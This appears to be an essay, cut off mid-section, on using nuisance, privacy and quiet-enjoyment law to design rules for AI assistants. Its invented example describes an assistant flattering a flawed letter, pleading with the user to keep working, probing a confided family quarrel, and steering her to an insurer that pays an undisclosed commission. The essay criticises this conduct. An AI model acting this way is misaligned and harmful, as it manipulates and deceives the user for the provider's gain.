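# Legal Protections of Attention as Guides for Non-Manipulative AI Assistants

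## What attention is, and how an assistant makes claims on it

Courts have long had to decide when a noise, a light, a visit or an unwanted call wrongs the person whose attention it takes. Their answers come from several branches of law, including nuisance between neighbours, landlords' promises to tenants, privacy, and constitutional cases about people who do not wish to listen. An AI assistant, meaning an AI system that converses with a person and may act or send messages on that person's behalf, now raises many similar disputes. The people who draft its rules can borrow tests that courts have already applied to real cases. This borrowing is a form of legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods, whether or not the law binds them.

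Nadia, an invented user, is putting her son to bed when her phone buzzes with a message from her assistant, which she has not opened for three days, suggesting a "weekly reflection". Later she opens it for help with a letter to her insurer about a rejected claim, and an offer of the paid plan fills the screen before she can type. Midway through the letter, the assistant remarks that she sounds low and asks whether she has made up with her sister after a quarrel she mentioned in the spring. When she says she will finish tomorrow, the assistant replies that it would be a shame to stop just as the letter is coming together, and she stays. The assistant calls her finished draft outstanding, although it gets the date of the accident wrong and leaves out what she wants the insurer to do. Then she asks which insurer to move to, and the assistant recommends one that pays a commission to the provider,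 the company that offers the assistant and sets its aims and defaults. It quotes the worst reviews of the rival insurers and does not mention the commission.

Each of these acts is a claim on attention, meaning an act by which an assistant or its provider takes, holds or redirects a person's attention. They go wrong in different ways. The buzz at bedtime came at the wrong hour, and a better message would not have made it more welcome. The offer came between Nadia and something she had come to use, and whether she can complain depends partly on what the provider had led her to expect. The question about her sister was quiet and perhaps kindly, but it drew on something she had confided months before. The plea came after she had said she was going. Nadia enjoyed the praise, so a search for acts that annoyed her would miss it. She had asked for the recommendation, and it came at a convenient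 moment in an even tone, but the problem is what it told her and what it left out.

A single rule against distracting the user would cover the buzz and probably the offer, but little else. Counting complaints would miss the praise and the commission, because Nadia does not know that she has anything to complain about. Blanket bans would prohibit too much. A buzz about a fraudulent payment is worth disturbing a bedtime for, a user who writes that she has stopped eating should be asked how she is, and some letters deserve to be called outstanding.

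### Four features of attention

The psychologist William James wrote in 1890 that everyone knows what attention is, but a 2019 paper was titled *No One Knows What Attention Is*. A rough definition is enough for legal purposes. In *“Quiet” Enjoyment*, the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo (2025) argues that American courts have implicitly protected a right to attention since the early twentieth century. He describes attention as scarce, rivalrous, cognitive and at least partly volitional, drawing these features from the economists Loewenstein and Wojtowicz. Their paper *The Economics of Attention* (2023) defines attention as the selective allocation of a scarce mental resource to some information-processing tasks at the expense of others. Most of this allocation happens automatically, but under their definition it counts as attention only if the person could in principle control it.

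A resource is scarce when its supply is limited or costly. Psychologists disagree about how attention is limited. Some compare it to a searchlight that can fall on only a few things at a time, and others to a fund of mental resources that tasks share and can use up. Designers have some reason to care which is right, because under the searchlight theory a notification takes a glance and the trouble of finding one's place again, while under the other theory a day of small interruptions could leave less attention for the evening.

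Attention is rivalrous because giving it to one thing withholds it from another. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz describe a 1957 experiment in which listeners heard two passages of prose at once, one in each ear, and could follow only one. The same research found that people had little trouble with a single passage played at double speed. At least in hearing, attention seems to be limited more by the number of separate streams than by the total amount of information. If that carries over to conversation, a long answer about the insurance letter may strain Nadia's attention less than a short remark about her sister in the middle of it. Constant distraction can cause large losses. Caputo cites a study of a New York school beside a railway, where sixth graders on the noisy side lagged those on the quiet side by as much as eleven months in reading. The gap disappeared after the railway noise was reduced.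 Phone notifications are not equivalent to passing trains, but the study shows that distraction can do lasting harm without physical contact.

A claim on attention is "cognitive" because it takes up the capacity to process information as well as the eyes and ears. That capacity includes working memory, which holds what people are currently thinking about, so a question can continue to occupy someone after they turn off the screen. Attending to something can also be painful or pleasant in itself. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz call this attention-based utility and give the example of looking at an embarrassing photograph of oneself, where nearly all of the harm comes from looking. An assistant's question about a family quarrel may hurt in much the same way, even if nobody else learns the answer.

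The last feature, volition, needs the most qualification. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz sort the mechanisms that direct attention into three groups. Bottom-up mechanisms respond automatically to a stimulus, such as a sudden sound. Top-down mechanisms depend on the person's own goals, memories and beliefs, and can take up to ten times as long to act, so a buzzing phone draws attention even when a person has resolved to ignore it. Motivational states such as boredom and curiosity fall between the two, because they arise involuntarily but change what a person then chooses to attend to. The assistant's plea to stay with the letter worked through this third group. Nothing forced Nadia to go on, and she decided to do so herself, but the assistant was partly responsible for her wanting to.

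Economists call a good excludable when its holder can keep others from consuming it. Attention is only partly excludable, because a person can close a door or look away but cannot decide not to hear a siren. *Does a Person Have a Right to Attention?* (Kärki and Kurki, 2023) argues that complete command of one's attention would require a severe brain dysfunction, and that nobody should want it, since the reflex that makes people notice a siren also warns them of an approaching car. People protect their attention indirectly, by arranging their surroundings. A surgeon switches off her phone before operating, and a writer rents an office away from the children. The law also mostly protects attention through the surroundings, by restraining whoever is making the noise.

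The right surroundings depend on the task. Kärki and Kurki distinguish concentration, which a student needs in an exam, from attentiveness, the openness to a whole field of events that the exam's invigilator needs. Distraction threatens the student's concentration, while the invigilator, like a driver, is more at risk from something absorbing. An assistant can cause both problems, and absorption is easy to overlook because a driver who is fascinated by a conversation on the motorway doesn't complain about it. An assistant's distractions can also be harder to block than street noise or notifications, because Nadia has no way to mute in advance one sentence in the middle of an answer she asked for.

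### Engagement optimization, sycophancy and manipulation

Some claims on attention are accidental, while others result from how a provider earns money or trains its model. Three terms describe most of the second kind.

*Engagement optimization* means designing or training a product to increase how often or how long people use it. The practice is older than AI assistants. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz point out that internet search and social media companies earn revenue from "user engagement", which in effect means attracting and redirecting people's attention. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with users or praising them beyond what the facts support, as the assistant did with a letter that had the wrong date. *Manipulation* is influence that works by evading or exploiting a person's judgement instead of giving it reasons. Its exact limits are disputed. A discount that really ends tonight gives Nadia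 a reason to decide tonight, whereas an invented deadline only exploits her fear of missing out. A real deadline that the provider renews every evening falls somewhere in between.

The three often occur together, but a rule against one will not stop the others. A provider that charges a flat subscription and would rather its users used less computing time may still release an assistant that flatters them. The slanted recommendation would probably have shortened Nadia's evening, but it could be worth more to the provider than another hour of her time. The provider's commercial interest is then in her choices rather than her time. Conversable Economist's *Economics of the Attention Economy* (2025) reports that some economists think AI may bring an "intention economy", in which companies use what they know about people to influence what those people intend.

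Any of this can happen without anyone at the provider wanting it. Developers commonly train a language model to predict text, and then train it further to produce answers that score well. The score may come from people who compare two answers and pick the better one, or from a second model that predicts their picks. Suppose that raters, given two equally accurate answers, choose the more flattering one 55 times in 100. Over many comparisons, training shifts the model towards whatever the winning answers have in common, so even a faint preference among raters can become a habit of the assistant. If the score also counts usage, such as whether the user sends another message or comes back the next day, training strengthens whatever tends to come before those events, such as a teasing question at the end of an answer or a reproachful goodbye. The score rises by the same amount whether a user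 stays because the help was good or because she felt guilty. Training also strengthens manipulation if playing on a rater's weakness wins more comparisons than giving reasons does. A provider can also produce such behaviour without any training, by writing the preferred insurer into the assistant's instructions. Anyone judging an assistant therefore needs to look at what it does and what its training rewarded, as well as what its makers intended.

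### Some legal vocabulary

A *tort* is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. The person who sues is the plaintiff, and the person sued is the defendant. *Analysis and Contents of Vol. 2 of Commentaries*, the outline of part of Blackstone's eighteenth-century treatise on English law, divides wrongs into public and private and calls the private ones civil injuries, which infringe the rights people have as individuals. Private nuisance and intrusion upon seclusion are both torts. Private nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with someone's use and enjoyment of land without physical entry. Intrusion upon seclusion is a highly offensive invasion of someone's solitude or private concerns. Quiet enjoyment is a promise that a landlord makes to a tenant, not a tort. Undue influence is a ground for setting aside a transaction that someone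 obtained by abusing trust or a dominant position.

A plaintiff who wins may receive damages, which is money, or an *injunction*, a court order to do something or stop doing it. In *Stodder v. Rosen Talking Machine*, a case from the 1920s, a Boston shop had been advertising its phonographs by playing records in the doorway. The injunction bound the company, its officers and its employees. It specified the machines and the place, which was the doorway and the floor just inside it, and forbade only playing records in a way that sent a certain amount of noise out of the shop. A good instruction to an assistant has a similar form, describing the forbidden conduct narrowly enough that everything else remains allowed.

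A *precedent* is an earlier decision that a court follows, or at least must consider, in a similar case, even if the facts are not identical. In *Shelburne, Inc. v. Crossan Corp* (1923), an Atlantic City hotel complained to the New Jersey Court of Chancery about a huge electric advertising sign that shone into its bedrooms. The judge applied to light the reasoning of a 1902 decision about the noise of baseball crowds, which had held that sounds people must put up with by day may be a nuisance during the hours of sleep. According to the University of Arizona's summary of the case, the court then barred the sign from operating after midnight.

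Kärki and Kurki use the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's terms to distinguish two senses of "right". A person has a *claim-right* when someone else owes her a duty, and a *liberty* when she is merely permitted to do something. Nadia has the liberty to ignore a plea to stay, but this doesn't mean the provider has a duty not to make her assistant plead. Most of the hard questions about assistants concern duties like this one.

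### From Blackstone to the loudspeaker

In the 1760s, Blackstone defined nuisance broadly as whatever "worketh hurt, inconvenience, or damage", and gave as remedies money and the removal of the offending thing. He thought a new market was on its face a nuisance to an old one if it was within seven miles and held on the same day, though a new school near an old one was not. Yet Caputo finds few traces of direct legal protection for attention before the modern era, and during the Industrial Revolution courts dealt mainly with physical damage.

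In 1890, the year James published his definition of attention, the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published *The Right to Privacy*. *Property and Projection* (Brady, 2020) explains how they gathered decisions from tort, contract and property law and argued that these already reflected an interest in privacy, which deserved protection of its own. Photography, recording devices and the newspaper trade had made privacy a pressing concern. Courts and legislatures later took up the idea.

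Electricity then gave neighbours new ways to disturb each other. Caputo reports that 8 per cent of American homes had electricity in 1907 and 68 per cent by the end of the 1920s, while the number of bookkeepers, typists and clerks more than tripled between 1900 and 1930. More people were doing work that needed concentration, and more machines could interrupt them. In 1906 a wealthy New Yorker, Julia Barnett Rice, founded the Society for the Suppression of Unnecessary Noise, and a year later Congress quieted steamboat whistles in federal waters. Lawsuits over phonographs and electric signs followed in the 1920s, and over amplified music and loudspeakers from the 1930s. Caputo infers the role of attention largely from the timing and facts of such cases. The judges wrote more often of comfort, sleep and health, though some mentioned reading and study.

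### What a designer has to decide

Anyone drafting rules for Nadia's assistant must first ask whether law made for neighbours and prying strangers can guide a product she chose to install and can delete. If it can, when may the assistant interrupt her, and for what? What may the provider sell her inside a service it has already promised? Which of the things she has confided may the assistant bring up? What should it do once she has said no, or goodnight? May it overpraise her letter because she likes the praise? How may it argue for one insurer over another? The drafter must then turn the answers into rules that a model can follow and a tester can check, and identify where the courts have no relevant experience and the provider must decide without it.

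## Whether law about neighbours and privacy can guide an assistant

Whether nuisance law can help Nadia depends on what judges were protecting when they silenced a loudspeaker. Their decisions have little bearing on a message inside an app if they cared only about land. But if they were protecting people's power to decide what to attend to, land was just where most disputes arose, and a designer could reuse the judges' tests elsewhere. Caputo argues that the judges were protecting attention all along, although few of those he relies on mention it.

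### Inferring a right from the outcomes

Caputo treats lawsuits as something like natural experiments. Plaintiffs assert a right, courts accept or refuse it, and over many cases a pattern shows which interests courts will defend. He begins with land because a person's rights are strongest on the land she owns or occupies. He chooses private nuisance over trespass because trespass requires entry onto the land, while a distraction can come from next door.

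He then sorts the harms in nuisance cases by seriousness. Vibrations from a quarry may crack a neighbour's foundations, which is physical damage. A stench may nauseate people without making them ill, which is physical discomfort. A noise may do neither and still stop someone from reading, working or resting. Where there is damage or discomfort, a court can decide the case on that ground, so the result is not evidence about attention. Caputo therefore looks for cases that plaintiffs win even though the facts rule out both, and he finds them in disputes over baseball. If unamplified cheering were physically unbearable, the people in the stands would stop, so it can hardly have injured neighbours a thousand feet away. He concludes that when those neighbours win, the court must have been protecting their attention.

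Some judgments describe the harm from noise as physical rather than as a loss of attention. In the 1902 baseball case, the judge declared that continued loud noise shortens life, and several neighbours swore in nearly the same words to a "physical annoyance". Caputo calls this harm inflation. Plaintiffs exaggerate because greater harm brings greater damages, and judges accept the exaggeration because physical harm is a safer basis for a ruling. He suspects that many complaints of lost sleep are also inflated, and that more nuisance cases concern attention than appear to.

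That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because Caputo can count judgments that mention only distraction as support, and also those that mention illness, by explaining the illness as exaggeration. The few courts that named distraction themselves provide better evidence. In 1925 a New Jersey court protected workers whom a neighbour's engines had hampered, "all by distraction, some physically as well". Other courts have been less willing to protect people from distraction. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Arkansas wrote that nuisance generally requires physical harm, though it added that this need not mean direct physical damage and cited with approval a ruling against barking dogs.

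### Comfort, property value and privacy

Judges could have reached the same results for other reasons, most likely to protect comfort. The legal encyclopedia *American Jurisprudence* defines a nuisance as anything that annoys or disturbs the free use of property, and counts freedom from annoyance as part of enjoying land. Caputo cites this to show that courts accept claims about distraction, but it also weakens his inference, because a judge who applies that definition can silence a loudspeaker without any theory of attention. His own categories also overlap, since he lists bad smells that sicken nobody among the attentional nuisances in one passage and classes smells that cause disgust as physical discomfort in another.

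A distraction that someone enjoys takes their attention without reducing their comfort. A resident may love the band next door and get no work done while it plays. A law that protects attention might therefore cover the praise Nadia liked, or a pleasant conversation with an assistant that uses up an evening she had meant for something else, but a law that protects comfort would not. People rarely sue over noise they like, so the nuisance cases give little indication of which interest the courts would have preferred.

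Protecting property value explains why only people with an interest in land can sue in private nuisance, while protecting attention does not. A phonograph in a shop doorway distracts a passer-by as much as the tenant upstairs, but only the tenant can sue. However, judges who cared only about property value could have awarded damages and let the noise continue. Many instead ordered quiet, sometimes at particular hours, and gave reading or study among their reasons. No case cleanly separates the two explanations, because anything that makes a house a bad place to think also makes it harder to sell.

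The argument for privacy draws on *Pollak*, a dispute over radio broadcasts on Washington's streetcars. A federal appeals court had defended the passengers' "freedom of attention", but in 1952 the Supreme Court restated their claim as one about privacy and rejected it. If privacy means control over information about oneself, it cannot explain the noise cases, because the owner of a loudspeaker learns nothing about the neighbours. If it means being let alone, it explains them well, but then it is hard to distinguish from what Caputo calls attention.

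A modest version of Caputo's thesis is still defensible. Courts have counted the ability to read, study and work as part of the enjoyment of land, and have restrained other people to protect it. But the cases do not show that the law protects attention for its own sake, and they do not establish a separate right that would apply to Nadia's phone as well as her house. The person drafting her assistant's rules can still borrow the courts' questions about the hour, the duration and what an ordinary person would put up with, because judges asked them regardless of which interest they had in mind.

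### How far a right to attention would reach

Scholars who argue openly for a right to attention disagree about how broad it should be. In *The Right to Attention*, Tran (2016) proposes a very broad right, based on the view that attention is property and part of individual dignity, and wants legislatures to enact it or courts to recognise it. It would let people refuse demands for their attention and free them from spam and unwanted advertisements. It would also let them consent without being informed and waive their understanding of an agreement. Tran is concerned, among other things, about states that require pregnant women to undergo ultrasounds against their will. The same right could work against users if it were written into an assistant's rules. A provider might treat Nadia's impatient tap on "skip" as waiving her right to be told that the recommended insurer pays a commission. A drafter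 who lets users decline information should make an exception for facts that protect them from the provider.

Anuj Puri's *The Right to Attentional Privacy* (2021) bases the right on personal autonomy. The right combines a negative liberty to keep out intrusive technology, which would include the bedtime buzz, with a positive liberty to hold off technology that is immersive, persuasive or addictive. Puri is especially concerned about "hypernudges", which are prompts that a company tailors to each person using data about them, and "supernormal stimuli", which trigger an instinct more strongly than the natural stimulus does. This account could cover the plea to stay with the letter and perhaps the flattery, neither of which resembles a noise. But good novels are immersive too, so the account needs a way to tell harmful techniques from merely absorbing ones.

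The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski defends a right to attention by comparing the mind with the body. Most people accept a right against significant bodily interference without consent. Chomanski argues that the usual reasons for it, such as owning oneself and running one's own life, apply equally to the mind, and that attention is central to almost everything the mind does. People can waive the right to attention, an ambulance siren may override it, and trivial distractions do not violate it. A distraction is more likely to be trivial if it is brief, rare, harmless or easy to avoid, which is close to a checklist for notifications. Chomanski takes no position on whether digital companies routinely violate the right. Users may regard seeing advertisements as a fair exchange for services they value, and researchers dispute how addictive those services are. A drafter who accepts the right therefore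 still needs evidence about how a particular message affects its recipients.

Kärki and Kurki consider only existing law, and find duties that depend on what a person is doing. A student sitting an exam can insist that the others keep quiet. A writer in a busy café may try to concentrate, but she has no claim to the other customers' silence. Even in the exam, a single sigh is too slight to count as a violation. A student may walk to the front to hand in a paper but may not pace the hall, even if both are equally distracting. Much the same holds for Nadia's letter. Interrupting her to ask for the date of the accident is part of the assistant's task, but asking about her sister is not.

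These writers also disagree about what it means to say that a right exists. For Kärki and Kurki, "the right to concentrate" is shorthand for duties that other people already owe, and creates no new ones. Caputo hopes that recognising an implicit right will help people make new demands on digital companies. If Kärki and Kurki are correct, old cases about phonographs will not give Nadia a claim against her provider. But legal alignment is still relevant, because a provider can take on a duty that no court would impose.

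### Obeying a rule and borrowing an idea

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways designers can use law. The first is to hold the system to the content of legal rules, so that an assistant marketing a product makes no fraudulent claims about it. The second is to have the system use lawyers' methods of interpretation. If its instructions tell it to "respect privacy" and a user asks it to identify the owners of anonymous social media accounts, the system would compare similar past cases and consider the instruction's purpose. The third is to use legal concepts and institutions as a blueprint. Agency law, for example, requires someone who acts for another person to stay within the authority that person has granted, and sometimes to check with them.

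Nadia's assistant could use law in three ways. The law on misleading advertising supplies standards for its insurance recommendation. If its instructions forbid disturbing her "without good reason", judges' reasoning about noise can help it decide whether to send a fraud alert at eleven at night. Although a subscriber is not a tenant, a landlord's promise of quiet enjoyment could serve as a blueprint for what a provider owes a subscriber.

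Kolt and colleagues would have AI systems comply with suitable laws "irrespective of whether" those laws apply to them, but whether a law applies still matters to a drafter. Some rules, such as those on deceptive selling, already bind the provider. The drafter must follow the version in force in the right country and may not relax it because users like the result. Other rules, such as the duty of loyalty that the law imposes on people in positions of trust, would bind a human who did the assistant's job. They do not bind the software, because current law does not treat AI systems as legal persons, but the drafter can ask what a human in that position would owe. Often no rule applies to anyone. For example, neither a friend who texts at bedtime nor an assistant that sends a single message commits a nuisance. In such cases the drafter is borrowing an idea from the law and may reshape it, but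 has to show why it fits and shouldn't tell users that the law requires the result.

Kolt and colleagues give public legitimacy as one of the main reasons to borrow from law. Developers write most of the rules that assistants now follow, with little outside scrutiny, whereas lawmakers in a democracy answer to the public and courts usually have to give reasons. Law also has long-tested methods for weighing conflicting interests. The original constitution for Claude, a set of principles the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model, contained values that could conflict and gave limited guidance on resolving those conflicts. Anthropic's later version tries to correct this. Legal rules also tend to be more detailed than company principles, because people have argued over their meaning in actual disputes.

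The public has accepted nuisance law as a way to settle quarrels between neighbours, but that legitimacy does not transfer well when a company uses the law as a model for notifications. The company decides which parts to keep, and the law's history does not make the company accountable for that choice. The law's methods transfer better. The same questions make sense for a buzzing phone as for a trumpet: how late it was, how long it went on, what good it did and how easily someone could have avoided it.

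Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound, meaning that compliance is necessary but not sufficient for good conduct. Much that matters falls outside the law. Nadia would have no case against an assistant for calling a poor letter outstanding. Lawmakers also wrote most laws with human limits in mind, and conduct that is harmless from a person may be harmful at AI's speed and scale. A neighbour who asks after Nadia's sister troubles one household, but an assistant that asks such questions by default can reach a million people in an evening. Strict compliance can also be a mistake. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit in a medical emergency. Similarly, an assistant that kept silent after ten o'clock without exception would hold back the fraud alert.

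### What courts have done with software

In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the chip maker Intel tried to use an old property tort to stop unwanted email. A disgruntled former employee had sent its current staff messages criticising the company. Intel said that the emails disrupted work, and sued for nuisance and for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property. It dropped the nuisance claim but won on trespass in two courts. The Supreme Court of California then reversed, because Intel had shown no actual injury to its computers, which had worked as intended. Employees had lost time reading the emails, but the court held that this no more injured the computers than the distress of reading an unpleasant letter injures the mailbox.

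The case shows that a property tort fits badly when the loss is one of attention. Trespass to chattels protected Intel's computers, but the emails had disturbed the employees using them. Because Intel had given up its nuisance claim, the court did not decide whether distracting email could be a nuisance. The case also shows a risk of a broad right to attention, since an employer could have used it to keep a critic from reaching its workers.

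*Attention Is All You Need*, a short law review article that shares its title with a famous AI paper, argues that American law has no framework for judging how digital systems shape perception. Caputo thinks the framework exists but courts have failed to acknowledge it. *Hamidi* fits the article's view better than Caputo's, at least where the unwanted message arrives on a screen. The practical difference is small, because both would build on the same nuisance and free speech cases.

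Lawyers have since turned to public nuisance. Unlike a private nuisance, which interferes with the plaintiff's use of her own land, a public nuisance unreasonably interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as the use of a highway or protection from a danger to health. Public authorities usually bring the case, and a private person can sue only if she has suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else. Since the plaintiff doesn't have to own land, the doctrine looks more promising against a company whose users are spread over millions of homes.

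American school districts and local governments have used public nuisance law against the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, alleging that addictive design harmed young people and left schools to deal with the consequences. Two California judges responded differently in 2024. In June, Carolyn Kuhl of the state court in Los Angeles threw out school districts' claims. In November, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court allowed much of the public nuisance case to go ahead. Neither ruling decided whether the platforms had caused the harm, because at that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would provide a remedy. Trials and appeals can overtake such rulings, so a drafter should check for later developments before relying on either.

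However the litigation ends, the concept of public nuisance is useful for thinking about aggregate harm. An assistant's single plea for a user to keep working on a letter may do too little harm to matter. But if the same plea keeps a tenth of all users up for an extra half hour, the provider has caused a large total loss that no single user would notice and only the provider has the data to detect.

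### Objections to the analogy

These doctrines protect land, but lawyers have applied them more widely before, so the plainest objection, that a phone isn't land, is not decisive. Caputo quotes the property scholar Bernard Rudden, who observed that concepts devised for land have long been used to handle abstract value. In 1943 the Supreme Court compared constant callers at the door to a neighbourhood glue factory. But land has a boundary that settles whose wishes prevail, and an app does not. When the phone buzzes in Nadia's house, the sound crosses that boundary. Once she opens the app, she is in surroundings the provider built, and the provider is more like her landlord or host than her neighbour. Nuisance is therefore a better guide to notifications than to conversation.

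Law also varies by country, and Caputo confines himself to American law apart from an English case or two. This variation is a serious difficulty for binding rules. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might govern, including where the system operates, where its servers are and where the developer or user is based, and these can all differ when a user travels. A drafter who only borrows ideas from law has more freedom and can look for protections that recur across countries. An English court protected a doctor's consulting room from a confectioner's machinery in 1879, and Finnish law, as Kärki and Kurki report, forbids roadside signs that may distract drivers. A few examples from Western countries do not prove a universal standard, and local custom should at least decide which hours count as night.

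Courts have also tolerated a great deal of intrusion. In 1968 the Supreme Court of Montana rejected a complaint about a children's baseball league with a parody of the poem "Casey at the Bat". That result is consistent with the doctrine, since the children had interests too and a balancing test should sometimes favour the people making the noise. The Industrial Revolution is a more troubling example. The legal historian Joel Brenner, on whom Caputo draws, concluded that nuisance law was in effect suspended in much of industrial England. As people came to tolerate more smoke and noise, the standard of what was reasonable loosened without courts having to change the written rules. The same could happen with phones, because if every app pesters its users for long enough, pestering becomes the ordinary interference that a reasonable person accepts. A drafter should therefore base the standard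 on what users say they want when asked, rather than on what other apps do.

Finally, users agree to terms of service, and judges often defer to these terms. Caputo doubts that this consent is real when the product may be addictive and the company knows far more than the user. Even if it is real, the contract settles only whether Nadia can sue. The provider still has to decide how her assistant should behave, and the contract does not oblige it to use every permission it has obtained. Asking for consent more often is a poor remedy, because asking Nadia every evening whether the assistant may interrupt her would itself interrupt her. European privacy law led websites to ask visitors about tracking cookies, and Caputo reports that the pop-ups have largely produced frustration and fatigue.

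An assistant can also protect attention. Caputo imagines one that works as a spam filter for the whole world, deciding which outside messages reach its user. He warns that it could instead develop like social media's recommendation algorithms and direct people towards whatever benefits the provider. Rules about interruption must therefore cover the messages an assistant passes on as well as those it writes. If an insurer pays to get past the filter, the provider has the same conflict of interest as it had over the commission.

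## When to interrupt: the test of private nuisance

The bedtime buzz was the closest Nadia's assistant came that evening to the kind of disturbance neighbours sue each other over. One buzz would not be a nuisance, but judges have had to decide when an annoyance becomes a wrong. They consider factors such as the hour and the purpose of the noise, and an assistant often has much of this information before it sends a message.

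### What a plaintiff has to prove

American courts often begin with the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law published by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts can choose whether to adopt it. In *Hall v. Phillips* (1989), the Supreme Court of Nebraska adopted part of it for damages claims. Gary Phillips had sprayed his corn with a long-lasting weedkiller. His neighbours, George and Jeanette Hall, said that wind had blown the treated soil onto their land and stunted their beans, but they did not accuse him of carelessness.

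Under the rule the judges adopted, Phillips was liable if he had caused an invasion of the Halls' use and enjoyment of their land, and the invasion was both intentional and unreasonable. (Negligence and abnormally dangerous activities are other routes to liability.) An invasion is intentional if the person wants to cause it, or knows that it is happening or is substantially certain to happen, even if they have a perfectly good reason for carrying on. Knowing of a serious risk is not enough, but someone who continues after learning of the invasion causes the rest of it intentionally. The judges sent the case back because it had not yet been decided whether Phillips met this standard.

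A provider could seldom claim ignorance under such a rule. When it sends a message to a million phones at 7:30 p.m., it can be practically certain that thousands of the recipients are putting a child to bed, even if it doesn't know that Nadia is one of them. It also has records of how many people dismissed the last such message unread.

The harm must also be significant. Section 821F of the Restatement limits liability to harm of a kind that a normal person in the community would suffer, or that would affect property in normal condition and use. The Texas Supreme Court holds that "nuisance" refers to a type of legal injury, not to the defendant's conduct. New Mexico's Court of Appeals, in a decision published by NMOneSource, held the operators of a plant liable regardless of how carefully they had tried to avoid the injury. For a drafter, this means judging a notification by how it affects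 the recipient's evening, even if the message is polite and well written.

### Weighing harm against usefulness

Under section 826 of the Restatement, an intentional invasion is unreasonable if the harm it does outweighs the usefulness of the conduct that caused it. The judge or jury takes the viewpoint of reasonable people looking at the whole situation, and considers the community's interests as well as those of the two parties. Section 827 lists the factors for weighing the harm, and section 828 lists those for weighing the usefulness. The table restates each factor as a question about a notification.

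| Factor in the Restatement | Question about a notification |
|---|---|
| **Gravity of the harm (section 827)** | |
| Extent of the harm | How long does the message keep the user from what she was doing, and how often do such messages come? |
| Character of the harm | Does it wake her, break her concentration, or only add a line to a list? |
| Social value of the use it interferes with | Was she sleeping, working, looking after someone or idly browsing? |
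| Suitability of that use to the locality | Do people normally do this at that hour and near that device? |
| Burden of avoiding the harm | Could she have avoided the message without losing alerts she needs? |
| **Utility of the conduct (section 828)** | |
| Social value of its primary purpose | Is the message mainly for her benefit, or mainly to bring her back to the app? |
| Suitability to the locality | Did she install the assistant for messages like this one? |
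| Impracticability of preventing the interference | Could the message have waited, or arrived without a sound? |

The word "primary" matters because the provider can claim that almost any message has some benefit to the user. It could describe its "weekly reflection" as good for Nadia's peace of mind. But if it sends the message only to people who have not opened the app for three days, the primary purpose is to bring them back.

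Software differs most from the activities in the old cases in how practicable it is to avoid the disturbance. A quarry cannot blast quietly, but nearly every message can appear on the screen silently or wait until the user next opens the app. A provider therefore has to justify the sound and timing of a message separately from its content. It can justify both for the fraud alert. A note that her insurer has changed its opening hours may be worth sending, but it does not justify interrupting her.

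Under the second limb of section 826, even very useful conduct is unreasonable if the harm is serious and the person causing it could compensate everyone similarly affected and still carry on. Idaho's Supreme Court rejected this rule in 1985, according to PastPaperHero's *Carpenter v. Double R Cattle Co*, a study aid. Some American courts also don't weigh utility in every case. In Nebraska, a plaintiff who wanted an injunction had only to show that the interference was substantial, and the judges in *Hall* adopted the Restatement's balancing only for damages claims. "The American test" is therefore shorthand for the most common approach.

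### The place, the hour and the work

*Sturges v Bridgman* (1879) is the classic authority on how location affects what counts as a nuisance. Bridgman, a confectioner, and his father had pounded ingredients in a mortar against the garden wall of their London house for some sixty years, and the noise troubled nobody until Dr Sturges built a consulting room on the other side. In the UK Supreme Court's *Fearn and others v Board of Trustees of the Tate Gallery* (2023), Lord Leggatt explains that the doctor won because Wimpole Street was mainly residential and many of its residents were doctors who saw patients at home. The same noise might have been lawful in Bermondsey, which was then full of tanneries.

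The sixty years gave Bridgman no right to continue. A person can acquire such a right only if the neighbour puts up with a wrong for long enough, and there was no wrong before the consulting room existed. Otherwise, Bridgman could have taken away part of his neighbour's rights when the neighbour had no power to object.

For an assistant, "locality" is a combination of hour, device and activity. A currency trader expects alerts at her desk while the markets are open, but not beside her bed. By the reasoning in *Sturges*, a user can also object to evening messages she has received for a year without complaining, although product teams are likely to argue otherwise. Suppose Nadia takes up an evening course. Her silence while the messages did her no harm does not commit her to accepting them now that she has something to study.

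Several American cases depended on what people were trying to do when the noise reached them. In *Wallace & Tiernan*, the 1925 New Jersey decision that named distraction as a harm, the plaintiff's staff were studying problems and observing tests while a neighbour's engines shook the building. Caputo reports that the court found the disturbance varied with each worker's occupation. A buzz likewise disturbs someone halfway through a calculation much more than someone sorting receipts.

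In *Meadowbrook Swimming Club v. Albert* (1938), Maryland's highest court considered a jazz band whose music reached houses on the surrounding hills. It accepted that the residents could not sleep or study, and stressed that they were normal people, not unusually delicate ones. In *Corbi v. Hendrickson* (1973), the same court upheld an injunction against a nightclub's rock music. The neighbours had complained that they could not concentrate on work or study, or practise the piano. They also presented measurements from a sound recorder, which the nightclub failed to keep out of evidence. A provider has access to far better measurements of how its messages affect people.

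Some of the most precise court orders came from baseball and softball cases. In 1939 the Supreme Court of Idaho held that night baseball games at a school field were a nuisance, partly because of the floodlights and the crowd. In a 1951 Kansas case, the court upheld a ban on using a softball ground's loudspeakers after ten at night but did not limit the noise that players and spectators could make with their own voices. A drafter can likewise keep a useful feature and remove the sound of its intrusive alert.

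In the baseball cases, Caputo also finds plaintiffs describing distraction as bodily harm. In a later Nebraska dispute over model aeroplanes, the plaintiffs blamed the noise for stomach problems, headaches and lost sleep, while four other neighbours testified that it did not bother them. Providers should expect similar exaggeration in complaints about an assistant if users can report only serious harms. A user who can choose only between "offensive" and "technical fault" will pick one of them, and the provider will not learn that the problem was the timing. It is better to ask directly whether the message came at a bad moment.

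### How long and how often

A short interference can be a nuisance, but duration and frequency affect both whether a court finds a nuisance and what remedy it grants. *Barnes Davison Thomas & Anor v Martin Craig Nicholas & Ors* (Court of Appeal, 2026) discusses several older English decisions on this. In *Cooke v Forbes* (1867), a manufacturer of matting complained that fumes from a neighbouring works discoloured his goods. Because this had happened only three times in four years, the court refused an injunction and left him to seek damages.

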